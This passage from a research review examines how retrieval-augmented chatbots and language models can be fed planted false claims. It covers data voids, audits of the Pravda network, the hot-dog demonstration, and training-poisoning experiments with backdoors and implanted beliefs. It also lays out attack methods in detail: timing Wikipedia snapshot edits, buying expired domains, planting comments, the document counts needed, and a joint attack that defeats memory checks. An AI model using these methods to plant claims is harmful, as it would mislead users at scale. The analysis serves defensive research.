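| Cybersecurity | 98.2% | −0.9 points |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the model's memory may have covered less than the document collection, and that GraphRAG favors retrieved material even when the model has knowledge of its own. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because they didn't measure closed-book accuracy. They also chose not to ask the model to check the evidence against its memory. Allowing a model to use its memory is a much weaker defense than the explicit comparison in Astute RAG, which helped GPT-5.2 reject most DenialRAG and CorruptRAG attacks on familiar facts. The result is therefore evidence against relying on permission alone, but it doesn't show how well an explicit check would work on the same questions.

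### Abstaining

A system could refuse to answer when the model can't confirm an answer from memory, but it would lose many correct answers, because only retrieval can answer no-prior questions. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, retrieval was right and memory wrong on about 10% of all questions. Answering only when the two agreed would have lost those correct answers, reducing plain RAG's accuracy from 55.5% to about 45%. For the weaker reader used by Li and colleagues, the same rule would have cut accuracy from 32.8% to at most 15.5%.

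A more selective system would abstain only when the retrieved evidence is false. To test this, Dai and colleagues built a benchmark of 36,266 multiple-choice questions based on facts from after February 2023. In one group of questions, the model receives a true passage and should follow it. In another group of equal size, the passage contains a false answer and the model should refuse. To make different models comparable, they supply the "memory" as text, which is either outdated or empty.

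When a model doesn't remember the answer and sees only one passage, a true passage and a well-written false one give it the same kind of evidence. A system that always follows the passage scores 100% on questions with true passages and 0% on questions with false ones, and a system that always refuses does the reverse. Any rule that can't tell the passages apart averages 50% over the two groups, no matter how often it refuses. To do better, a system needs some other clue. In one of the benchmark's examples, the false passage gives a new phone the previous generation's processor, which a model might recognize as too old, but an attacker has no reason to leave such a clue.

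Dai and colleagues' system, BRIDGE, estimates how far each question depends on retrieval, searches more widely when that dependence is high, and refuses to answer if neither the supplied memory nor the retrieved passages seem credible. They report accuracy 5% to 15% higher than other methods across the whole benchmark, including questions that the supplied memory can answer. For facts that postdate the model's training, their training labels put all the weight on retrieval. That is sensible when nobody has tampered with the search results, but it leaves the system dependent on agreement between passages, which an attacker can manufacture by flooding.

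Another defense is to generate several answers and abstain if the reasoning behind them differs. Liang and colleagues tried this with three responses per question. It stopped roughly 10% of attacks on the geography and medical questions and was ineffective on the cybersecurity ones. A model with no knowledge of its own can reason quite consistently from false evidence.

Abstaining also helps an attacker who only wants to keep the system from answering. Zhou and colleagues tested a "jamming" attack, in which one planted document is meant to make the system refuse. It succeeded on 20% to 23% of Natural Questions without a defense and on at most 2% with TrustRAG. But Llama could answer 70% of those questions from memory, so the test doesn't cover the harder case, where retrieved passages conflict and memory can't settle the matter. If a system refuses whenever that happens, a single contradictory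 page can stop it from answering.

### Retrieving more or requiring another kind of source

Retrieving more passages helps only if the longer list includes more genuine passages that answer the question. Tan and colleagues argue that planting enough passages to defeat PRA-RAG takes substantial resources. This is plausible for popular subjects, but a question the model cannot answer from memory may have few genuine passages to counter the planted ones.

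Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence here. They found that retrieval and memory conflicted most often when about one passage in ten contained the correct answer, and much less often when none did. They infer that when there is little to find, a search returns irrelevant passages more often than wrong ones. A planted passage could then be the only one retrieved that answers the question, even if the search returned more results of the same kind.

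Filtering can also reduce clean accuracy more when the list of retrieved passages is longer. When Li and colleagues retrieved 20 passages, CoordGuard's always-filter mode held attack success to 10.3%, but it removed an average of 15.8 passages per question. Clean accuracy was 12.1%, compared with 20.4% without the filter. When the model can't answer a question from memory, a good passage that the filter removes may have been the only basis for a correct answer.

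The remaining option is to use a different kind of evidence, such as where a document came from. Liang and colleagues added a trust score to every text in the MuSiQue collection, giving clean sources five out of five and questionable ones three. Attack success fell from 89.2% to 45.7%, a far larger drop than when they let the model use its own knowledge. But the experiment assumed that someone had already rated the sources correctly, and almost half of the attacks still succeeded.

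Liang and colleagues don't report how the scores affected accuracy without an attack. Any loss would probably be on subjects covered only by small or new sources, which have had little chance to earn a high score. A rule that required confirmation from a second, independent source would be stricter. It would reject any correct answer that only one source had published, and many private records have no second source.

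## Data voids observed in deployed search chatbots

Questions that a model can't answer from memory are riskiest when the web also has little credible material on them. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, called these gaps data voids years before chatbots began searching the web. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines them as search terms for which the relevant data are "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic".

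### Voids in search engines

A search engine ranks whatever pages match the query. If few good pages match, poor ones reach the first page of results, and most people don't look past that page. On Bing, less than 3% of queries led to a second page of results.

Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. A search for its name returned mostly weather and property pages that companies generate automatically for every town. They judged that anyone who published a page about the town and did a little search optimization could easily reach the front page of results.

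A void can also appear suddenly. When a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, many people searched for a town that almost nobody had written about. Activists on Twitter and Reddit falsely linked the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement, and within hours the claim reached the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran a story about the rumor, and search engines shortened its headline to the part that stated the claim as fact.

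In a longer 2019 report, Golebiewski and boyd distinguish five types of void. The last column of the table is an inference about chatbots, which their report doesn't cover.

| Type | How the void arises | What a chatbot's model probably knows |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for a name before reporters have covered it | Nothing about the event |
| Strategic new terms | Manipulators coin a phrase, publish pages about it, then spread it | Nothing, or only the manipulators' version |
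| Outdated terms | Writers stop using a term that people still search for | Often a good deal, though it may be old |
| Fragmented concepts | Political camps use different words, so each search finds one side | Often both sides |
| Problematic queries | A term has long returned harmful pages, and few better pages use it | Often enough to recognize the problem |

In the first two types, no credible passages compete with the planted ones, and the model has no prior knowledge to check them against. A single planted page can therefore be enough to determine the answer.

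The model may still have some general knowledge to draw on. If a president had bought a famous building with stolen aid, many newspapers would have covered it, so the lack of coverage is evidence against the claim. A lack of coverage is much weaker evidence against a claim about the capture of a small village or the quality of an obscure product.

### The hot-dog experiment

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily one person could fill a data void. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist and put himself first.

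*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account of the results. Less than 24 hours later, the Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of Google Search, and ChatGPT all repeated the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a statement that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. The systems apparently judged the page's credibility partly by the page's own claims.

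The chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching, not through poisoned training data as Schneier's title suggests, because developers don't train and release a new model within a day of a page's publication. The subject was also a nearly perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic.

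Germain described two further cases in an interview, Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. In one, he had published a ranking of invented traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, Google's AI Overview named two of the officers and described their routines.

The other attempt failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that ranked herself first at eating hot dogs, but the chatbot she tested still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because his claim now appeared in several places, including some blog posts and a BBC article that called it false. If so, the first false claim to fill a void can benefit from later coverage, even coverage that debunks it. The extra pages might look like agreement between sources, although they all trace back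 to one invented article.

One reporter ran this demonstration and published no count of questions or repeated runs, so it doesn't provide a success rate. It also doesn't show why Claude resisted. Claude may have read the article and doubted it, or its search may never have returned the article. According to a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, Claude searches with Brave, Gemini uses Google's own index, and OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google (FDD, 2026).

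Companies use the same method for profit. Germain found chatbots repeating promotional material about personal finance, and reviews of a medical product that relied on a fake study the manufacturer had put online.

### The Pravda network and NewsGuard's audit

The best-known dispute about planted web pages concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network started in April 2022 and publishes in dozens of languages, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles a year.

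Few people read these sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the network was writing for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The articles could reach a chatbot through its search results or training data.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question, the "leading" prompt assumed that the claim was true, and the "malign" prompt tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. The chatbots cited Pravda articles in 56 responses, or 12%.

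### The study by Alyukov and colleagues

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four of the same chatbot brands about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. Of the responses, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to the Pravda network. They found little evidence of successful grooming and concluded that gaps in credible coverage explained the results better.

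| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Questions | 15 claims, each in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them based on NewsGuard's |
| Repetition | One response per prompt and chatbot | Eight runs per question and chatbot, split between the UK and Switzerland |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Language | English in the published examples | English |
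| Counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a warning to be cautious | Confirming it |
| Repeated the claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The two studies differ much less on how often chatbots cited the network than on how often they repeated its claims. Scoring explains some of the difference in repeated claims. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 20 responses linked to Pravda and described the claim as unverified or the subject of conflicting reports. NewsGuard might have counted those as misinformation, which would raise the study's rate from 5% to about 10%. Similar responses without a Pravda link could raise it further.

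The style of the prompts probably explains more. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the claim or asked for misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found sources linked to the Russian state in almost a quarter of responses to malicious prompts and just over 10% of responses to neutral ones. If NewsGuard's leading and malign prompts also produced false claims about twice as often as its innocent ones, the innocent ones would have done so about 20% of the time, still well above 5% or 10%. Prompt style and scoring may therefore not account for the whole difference.

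Both studies used the same wording for one NewsGuard question, which allows a closer comparison. The question was whether fighters of the Azov battalion, a Ukrainian unit, had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. In NewsGuard's test, four of ten chatbots repeated the false claim and cited Pravda articles. In the later study, Grok linked to Pravda in six of its eight runs, and the other three chatbots never did. The results are roughly consistent, given that the comparison covers only one question and different chatbots.

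The choice of chatbots could also matter, because NewsGuard included smaller services, such as You.com and Mistral's Le Chat, and did not publish results for each one. The weeks between the tests may also have helped the chatbots, because NewsGuard had put corrections for some of the claims online in its report and the companies had time to respond. Language is unlikely to explain the gap.

Sample size explains little of the difference between the study's rate and NewsGuard's. The study's 416 responses come from only 13 questions, and most chatbots gave nearly the same result each time a question was repeated. Copilot, for instance, linked to Pravda in all eight runs of three questions. The study therefore has closer to 52 separate observations, one for each pairing of a question and a chatbot, and NewsGuard's rate is based on 15 claims.

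### How well voids explain the results

Alyukov and colleagues base their explanation on which questions produced Pravda links. All 34 links came from the ten narrower questions, and none came from the three about widely covered claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine.

This pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is limited. Five of the ten narrow questions produced no links, and 28 of the 34 links came from Copilot. The other six came from Grok's answers about the effigy claim, which NewsGuard describes as widely debunked, so that topic may not have been a data void. Alyukov and colleagues also didn't measure how much credible material a search would have returned for each question.

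The false answers are even harder to trace from the links. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim, and it never linked to Pravda. Its errors could have come from other websites, training or guessing. Alyukov and colleagues consider guessing unlikely, partly because several chatbots made the same errors, but say they can't rule it out.

There is also less disagreement about data voids than the dispute suggests. In *AI and Data Voids*, NewsGuard editor Sadeghi (2025) reports that chatbots did well on heavily covered events. For example, all but one of the leading chatbots correctly described the Bucha massacre as a Russian atrocity. Chatbots did worse on obscure subjects and in languages with less reliable news.

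Sadeghi argues that propagandists exploit data voids deliberately. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a missile had killed a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen in Ukraine. Denmark's military said that no such instructor existed. Whoever invented the instructor created a void, because the name had previously been associated online only with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to the United States. Both You.com and Meta's chatbot repeated the claim that Hansen had been killed.

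Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network doesn't seem to target voids, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a good argument against careful targeting, but a network that publishes millions of articles on all kinds of subjects will fill many voids without choosing them. Evidence of a void is not evidence against manipulation, or vice versa, because a planted page can reach the reader model as a result of a void.

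### Audits from 2026

Three larger or newer audits produced rates that differ even more widely. Demos, a British think tank, studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda group founded by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Of 3,000 answers, about one in six supported or amplified the group's claims, another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the audit. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that Demos had tested a retired model through the developer interface, so the results didn't describe the public ChatGPT.

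The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit, built its questions from known data voids. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports 128 answers from each of two models on contested or false claims. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) used a much broader sample, with 6,000 questions and nearly 90,000 responses.

| Audit | Models | Source of the questions | Result |
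|---|---|---|---|
| Demos, July | Five | Claims from one propaganda group | About 17% of answers supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI, October | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover | 70% and 71% of answers repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro, December | Five | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% of answers matched a propaganda narrative, even on questions drawn from propaganda |

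Greene and Shapiro say earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small, but a small sample makes an estimate less precise without pushing it upward. The high rates more likely come from how researchers chose the questions, which Greene and Shapiro also criticize. Their own study is much better evidence of how often people asking about Ukraine will encounter propaganda. However, a low average across thousands of questions is compatible with a high rate on the few that fall into a data void, and an attacker can target those few.

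GDI's 70% also includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of these answers and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers on these claims. The last two figures are probably better for comparison with the other audits.

One GDI question was whether Russia had taken Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Over eight runs, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact, so a single run could have put Mistral in any category. GDI states that mainstream outlets did not report the capture because it had not happened. In a data void, though, auditors also have little evidence, and some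 contested claims about small places could turn out to be true.

### Search, training and unseen defenses

These observations show that deployed chatbots repeat planted claims, including on serious subjects, but they rarely show how a claim got into an answer. Germain's experiment is unusually clear because he invented the claim and the chatbots repeated it the next day. The Pravda network copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot that repeats one may have found it on another site. Sadeghi reports that in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots no longer cited Pravda but repeated the same kinds of claims from other propaganda sources.

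Counting citations can overstate or understate a site's influence on a chatbot's answers. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, one of which left no citations.

The model may also have learned the claim in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. Models could therefore have learned from these pages, but the finding doesn't prove that any particular model did.

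Asking a model questions with search turned off partly tests its memory. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes such a test, run by the Institute of the Estonian Language in June 2026. The institute asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Claude models did best and Mistral's came in the bottom third, although a Claude model graded the answers. In GDI's test, which had search turned on, Claude still repeated most of the contested claims. The two tests used different questions and models, but together they suggest that resistance to familiar propaganda gives limited protection on subjects the model has never encountered.

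GDI also tried removing suspect pages from Claude's search results, using an exclusion list of 191 sites. This cut the number of answers that drew on those sites from 30 of 34 to one. Similar numbers of answers agreed with the claim in the two conditions, 10 in one and 13 in the other, but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. The remaining agreement could have come from sites missing from the list, from Claude's memory or from the wording of the question.

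A chatbot can also face a data void when good pages are online. FDD points out that many large Western news organizations put their articles behind paywalls or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media are free to read. A person with a newspaper subscription might find a reliable account that the chatbot can't open.

None of these audits shows which defense, if any, a chatbot was using. A correct answer could mean that the search engine ranked the planted page too low, that a filter removed it, that the model compared it with other pages, or that the model gave it little weight. So the hot-dog result doesn't show that TrustRAG or Astute RAG would fail on the same question, and Claude's resistance doesn't show that a similar defense works. Auditors would need the retrieved pages and the system's settings to find out, and the companies hold both. Separating the effect of search from that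 of training would also require models that differ only in whether their training data contained the planted claim.

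## Training experiments that make the model's memory agree with a planted claim

Researchers who train their own models can control whether the training data contain a planted claim, which outside auditors of chatbots can't do. Their experiments test the assumption behind every memory-based defense that the attacker didn't influence the model's memory.

### How web text becomes training data

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly web text and acquires most of its factual knowledge. In post-training, developers use much smaller sets of selected examples to turn the model into an assistant. They may also continue pretraining an existing model on newer text, which *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes as increasingly common. An attacker who only publishes web pages can influence the initial and continued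 pretraining, but rarely the examples used in post-training.

Most web text never reaches a model's training data. A crawler first has to visit a page. Software then extracts the main text, and filters discard duplicates, unwanted languages and low-quality writing.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to get chosen material into a dataset. One uses the fact that some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content later. If a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve something else. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of images with captions.

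The other method, which is more relevant to text, exploits the copies of Wikipedia that its operators make twice a month and that developers use for training. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but articles are copied in a predictable order, so a false edit made just before an article is copied can stay in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated conservatively that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. They made no such edits. They recommended copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to revert bad ones.

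Wikipedia is now a small part of the training data, at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied comment sections, which exist on many kinds of site. They simulated planted comments on crawled pages and measured how many got through each stage of preparation:

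| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these gives 0.13%, the share of crawled pages that could carry a planted comment into the training data. Most pages drop out because they have no comment section. About 4% of the comments an attacker posted would survive. The filters mostly reject pages for reasons unrelated to the attack, since pages with ordinary comments passed at a rate (7.2%) similar to that of pages with planted ones (5.5%).

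The 0.13% is a share of documents, whereas most training experiments report shares of tokens. The planted texts averaged 37.5 words. If the average page had 750 words, an attacker who left one comment on every available page would supply less than 0.01% of the training text. Graf and colleagues used the Dolma 3 pipeline, and commercial developers may filter their data differently.

### Why a backdoor is different from a false belief

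Poisoned training data can give a model a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. It can also give the model a false belief, which needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject. Of the two, only a false belief would make the model's closed-book answer to an ordinary question agree with a planted passage.

The best-known result on small amounts of poison concerns backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 installed the backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the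 largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues didn't test factual claims, so their result doesn't establish that 250 web pages can make a model believe a false one. A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so clean text hardly teaches the model a different response to it. When a false claim is about a well-known subject, true statements about that subject counteract it, and a larger dataset contains more of them. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behavior needs more documents and whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

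The difference is probably smaller for invented or very obscure subjects. Their names can be as rare as a trigger phrase, so little or no text contradicts the attacker. A fixed number of documents might be enough to plant a claim in a model of any size, but this extrapolates from the backdoor result.

### Pretraining experiments on beliefs

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested both backdoors and false beliefs. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained them. They tested the false beliefs with 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative.

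After post-training, the poisoned models still favored the attacker's answers more often than clean models did, on questions about both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas is slightly smaller than California. The paper is known for showing that poisoning 0.001% of the data can be enough, but Zhang and colleagues tested that lower rate only for the gibberish backdoor.

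They considered the 0.1% rate practical because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their data, so altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison up to 0.27% of the total. Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of Dolma 3, where the same calculation gives about 0.004%. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, since one counts documents, but an attacker who relied on Wikipedia alone would probably fall well short of 0.1% of a modern dataset.

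Graf and colleagues pretrained smaller models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favored one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements that favored the attacker's choice. Clean models did so a little over half the time. They then fine-tuned the models on clean instruction-following examples.

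They give the amount of poison as a share of the training text, but larger models also trained on more text. Converting the shares into approximate token counts allows a comparison between models that saw similar amounts of poison:

| Model size | Poison share | Poisoned tokens | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
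| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 150 million | 0.1% | 6.0 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |

Before fine-tuning, similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects, even when the poison's share of the data differed tenfold. This resembles what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, but the evidence is weaker because Graf and colleagues didn't design their experiment to test for this pattern, and a preference between car brands is partly a matter of opinion. Training data contain far less text that contradicts such a preference than text that contradicts a false height for Mount Everest.

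After fine-tuning, most of the effect disappeared. The larger models kept less than 15% of the original shift, compared with about 40% in the smallest. When the poison was ordinary text without chat markers, the largest model showed no remaining shift, even at the highest poison rate.

This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' results, which showed false beliefs persisting in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear effect of size. The two groups used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues wrote all their poison as chats, the format they later used to test the models, but neither difference clearly explains the conflicting results. It is therefore unclear how much of a planted belief normally survives post-training. This matters because nearly every deployed chatbot has been post-trained.

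### How firmly models hold implanted facts

A model could repeat a planted answer without using it in any other context. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply fine-tuning can implant a false fact. For each of 24 false facts of varying plausibility, they separately fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant, on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

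For example, they taught a model that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, estimate a bakery's maintenance costs and defend the temperature against a second model over four rounds of debate. In other tests, they told the model that its training had included something false, or gave it more time to reason.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
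|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | A test of the model's internal activity couldn't tell these facts from genuine knowledge |
| Event before the end of training | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 | The belief usually survived challenges, and three of five facts passed the internal test |
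| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | The belief usually survived challenges, but the internal test detected it |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The model used the law in physics problems but could reject it when asked to find errors in a text |

Plausibility matters in training as well as in retrieved text. How likely the original model was to give the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well the model learned the planted claim. Falsehoods close to the model's prior knowledge are a greater problem as a result, because a memory check is least likely to reject them and they are also the easiest to plant in memory.

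Other signs of reliability mattered much less. Removing the names of credible institutions from the documents hardly changed the results. Adding a notice that the document was false also made little difference, except for the obvious errors. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will discount text from a dubious source, or even text that carries a warning.

Planted beliefs typically emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens, and larger models were no harder to influence. Slocum and colleagues developed the method as a tool for developers, and it gives anyone planting a claim an unrealistic advantage because synthetic documents made up half of the fine-tuning data and the models had no later post-training to weaken the new belief. The experiment is good evidence that a false belief can become hard to distinguish from real knowledge,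 but it gives little reason to think a web campaign could produce such a belief.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on documents that followed a list of facts, to make them believe whatever the list in the prompt contained. This worked better than giving the facts to an ordinary model, but the beliefs gave way under repeated objections more often than beliefs trained directly into a model. An attacker's text may therefore have a more lasting effect in the training data than in material the model reads only when it answers.

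### What a planted fact changes in practice

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) compared models' direct answers with decisions based on those answers. They continued training eight models on false statements about countries' capitals, with 1,000 statements per country, and trained a matched set of models on true ones. A simple program then asked a model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and used the answers to choose one of eight cities.

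| Model | Preferred the false capital when asked directly | Game ended on the false capital: true / false training | Game accuracy: true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 84.2% / 78.9% |

The false statements almost completely changed the direct comparisons but had a much smaller effect on the game. This is a problem for existing memory checks such as those in Astute RAG and TrustRAG, which rely on asking the model directly what it knows about the question. It also suggests that asking several indirect questions and checking whether the answers are consistent might work better.

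A check that asks indirect questions would probably work best against crude poison, such as the short, templated statements that Tian and Rizoiu planted. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents made models apply a false fact much more widely than training on paraphrases of one text, although both gave similar results on direct questions. An attacker who planted varied documents could therefore make the model's answers to many of the indirect questions agree with the false claim too.

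In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a far larger share than a web campaign could realistically achieve.

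The models then wrote summaries and briefings about the fires. Those trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after corrected training and one after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. In a follow-up test, the word "arrests" was enough for models to learn the false story, even when it appeared next to the correct count of 24.

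A search for the exact false number would therefore miss much of what such a model has learned. An attacker who controls a retrieved page could also benefit, because the model's memory might agree with the general story and the page could then supply the details.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues added false medical information to a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to a summary from a US health agency (AHRQ PSNet, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). Tian and Rizoiu note that clinicians judged the harm in the generated passages without knowing which model had written them. The study supports the general concern about poisoned training data, but producing harmful medical text is easier than making a model agree with one chosen claim.

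### The joint attack

In a joint attack, the attacker plants the same claim in the model's training data and in the documents it searches. A defense that compares retrieved passages with the model's memory then finds that they agree, because both contain the planted claim.

Suppose the system gives the false answer only when the retrieved passages and the model's memory both support it. The probability of failure is then

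P(both fail) = P(retrieval fails) × P(memory gives the same false answer, given that retrieval fails)

If retrieval fails on 30% of the questions that an attacker targets, and the model's memory independently produces the same error on 2%, both fail on 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, or 0.6%. If one campaign raises the memory error rate to 50%, both fail on 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15%. The system then fails 25 times as often, even though the attacks on retrieval are no more effective.

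| Memory gives the same false answer | Both fail | Reduction in failures due to the memory check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 50-fold |
| 5% | 1.5% | 20-fold |
| 10% | 3% | 10-fold |
| 25% | 7.5% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 15% | 2-fold |

These probabilities are illustrative. The 50% figure assumes a very successful campaign, and the experiments don't directly estimate how well a real campaign would do. The small shifts that Graf and colleagues measured after fine-tuning suggest a figure much closer to the top of the table, at least for widely discussed brands. Slocum and colleagues produced beliefs strong enough for the bottom row, but they used a method that isn't available to an outside attacker. For an invented subject, the figure could be high even with a modest amount of planted text, because the model would have learned nothing else about the subject.

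The 2% figure may also be too low even without an attack on training. The same misconception can appear on current web pages and in older training data, and an attacker can choose questions that the model already gets wrong. Either can make errors in memory and retrieval correlated.

The formula understates the problem for a defense that counts the model's memory as an extra vote, because a poisoned memory can break a tie between passages in the attacker's favor. In that case, the defense would work better without the memory vote.

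Slocum and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a joint attack. They gave models simulated web search results containing a detailed account of either the true fact or the false one. The true account substantially reduced belief in an implanted falsehood. The false account made unmodified models accept a claim they would otherwise have rejected. The two effects were about equally strong for most kinds of fact.

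This suggests that poisoning memory adds little against an undefended reader, which tends to follow a convincing retrieved document anyway. It helps the attacker mainly against defenses that use the model's memory to decide whether to trust the document. Even then, an accurate search result can correct a poisoned memory, so the attacker still has to keep accurate passages out of the retrieved set or outnumber them.

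The case for the joint attack is inferred from three separate findings: poisoned text can reach training data, training can implant false beliefs, and readers and defenses give weight to agreement between memory and retrieval. None of the training experiments above also poisoned a searched collection and measured whether a defense such as Astute RAG or TrustRAG accepted the planted claim.

### Delay, filtering and true text

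The main practical obstacle for the attacker is delay. A planted page can appear in a chatbot's search results within a day, as the hot-dog article did, but it can affect the model's memory only after a developer crawls the page, trains a model on it and releases that model. This delay rules out most claims about breaking news, but a false claim about a product, a company's history or a long-running conflict could still help the attacker a year later.

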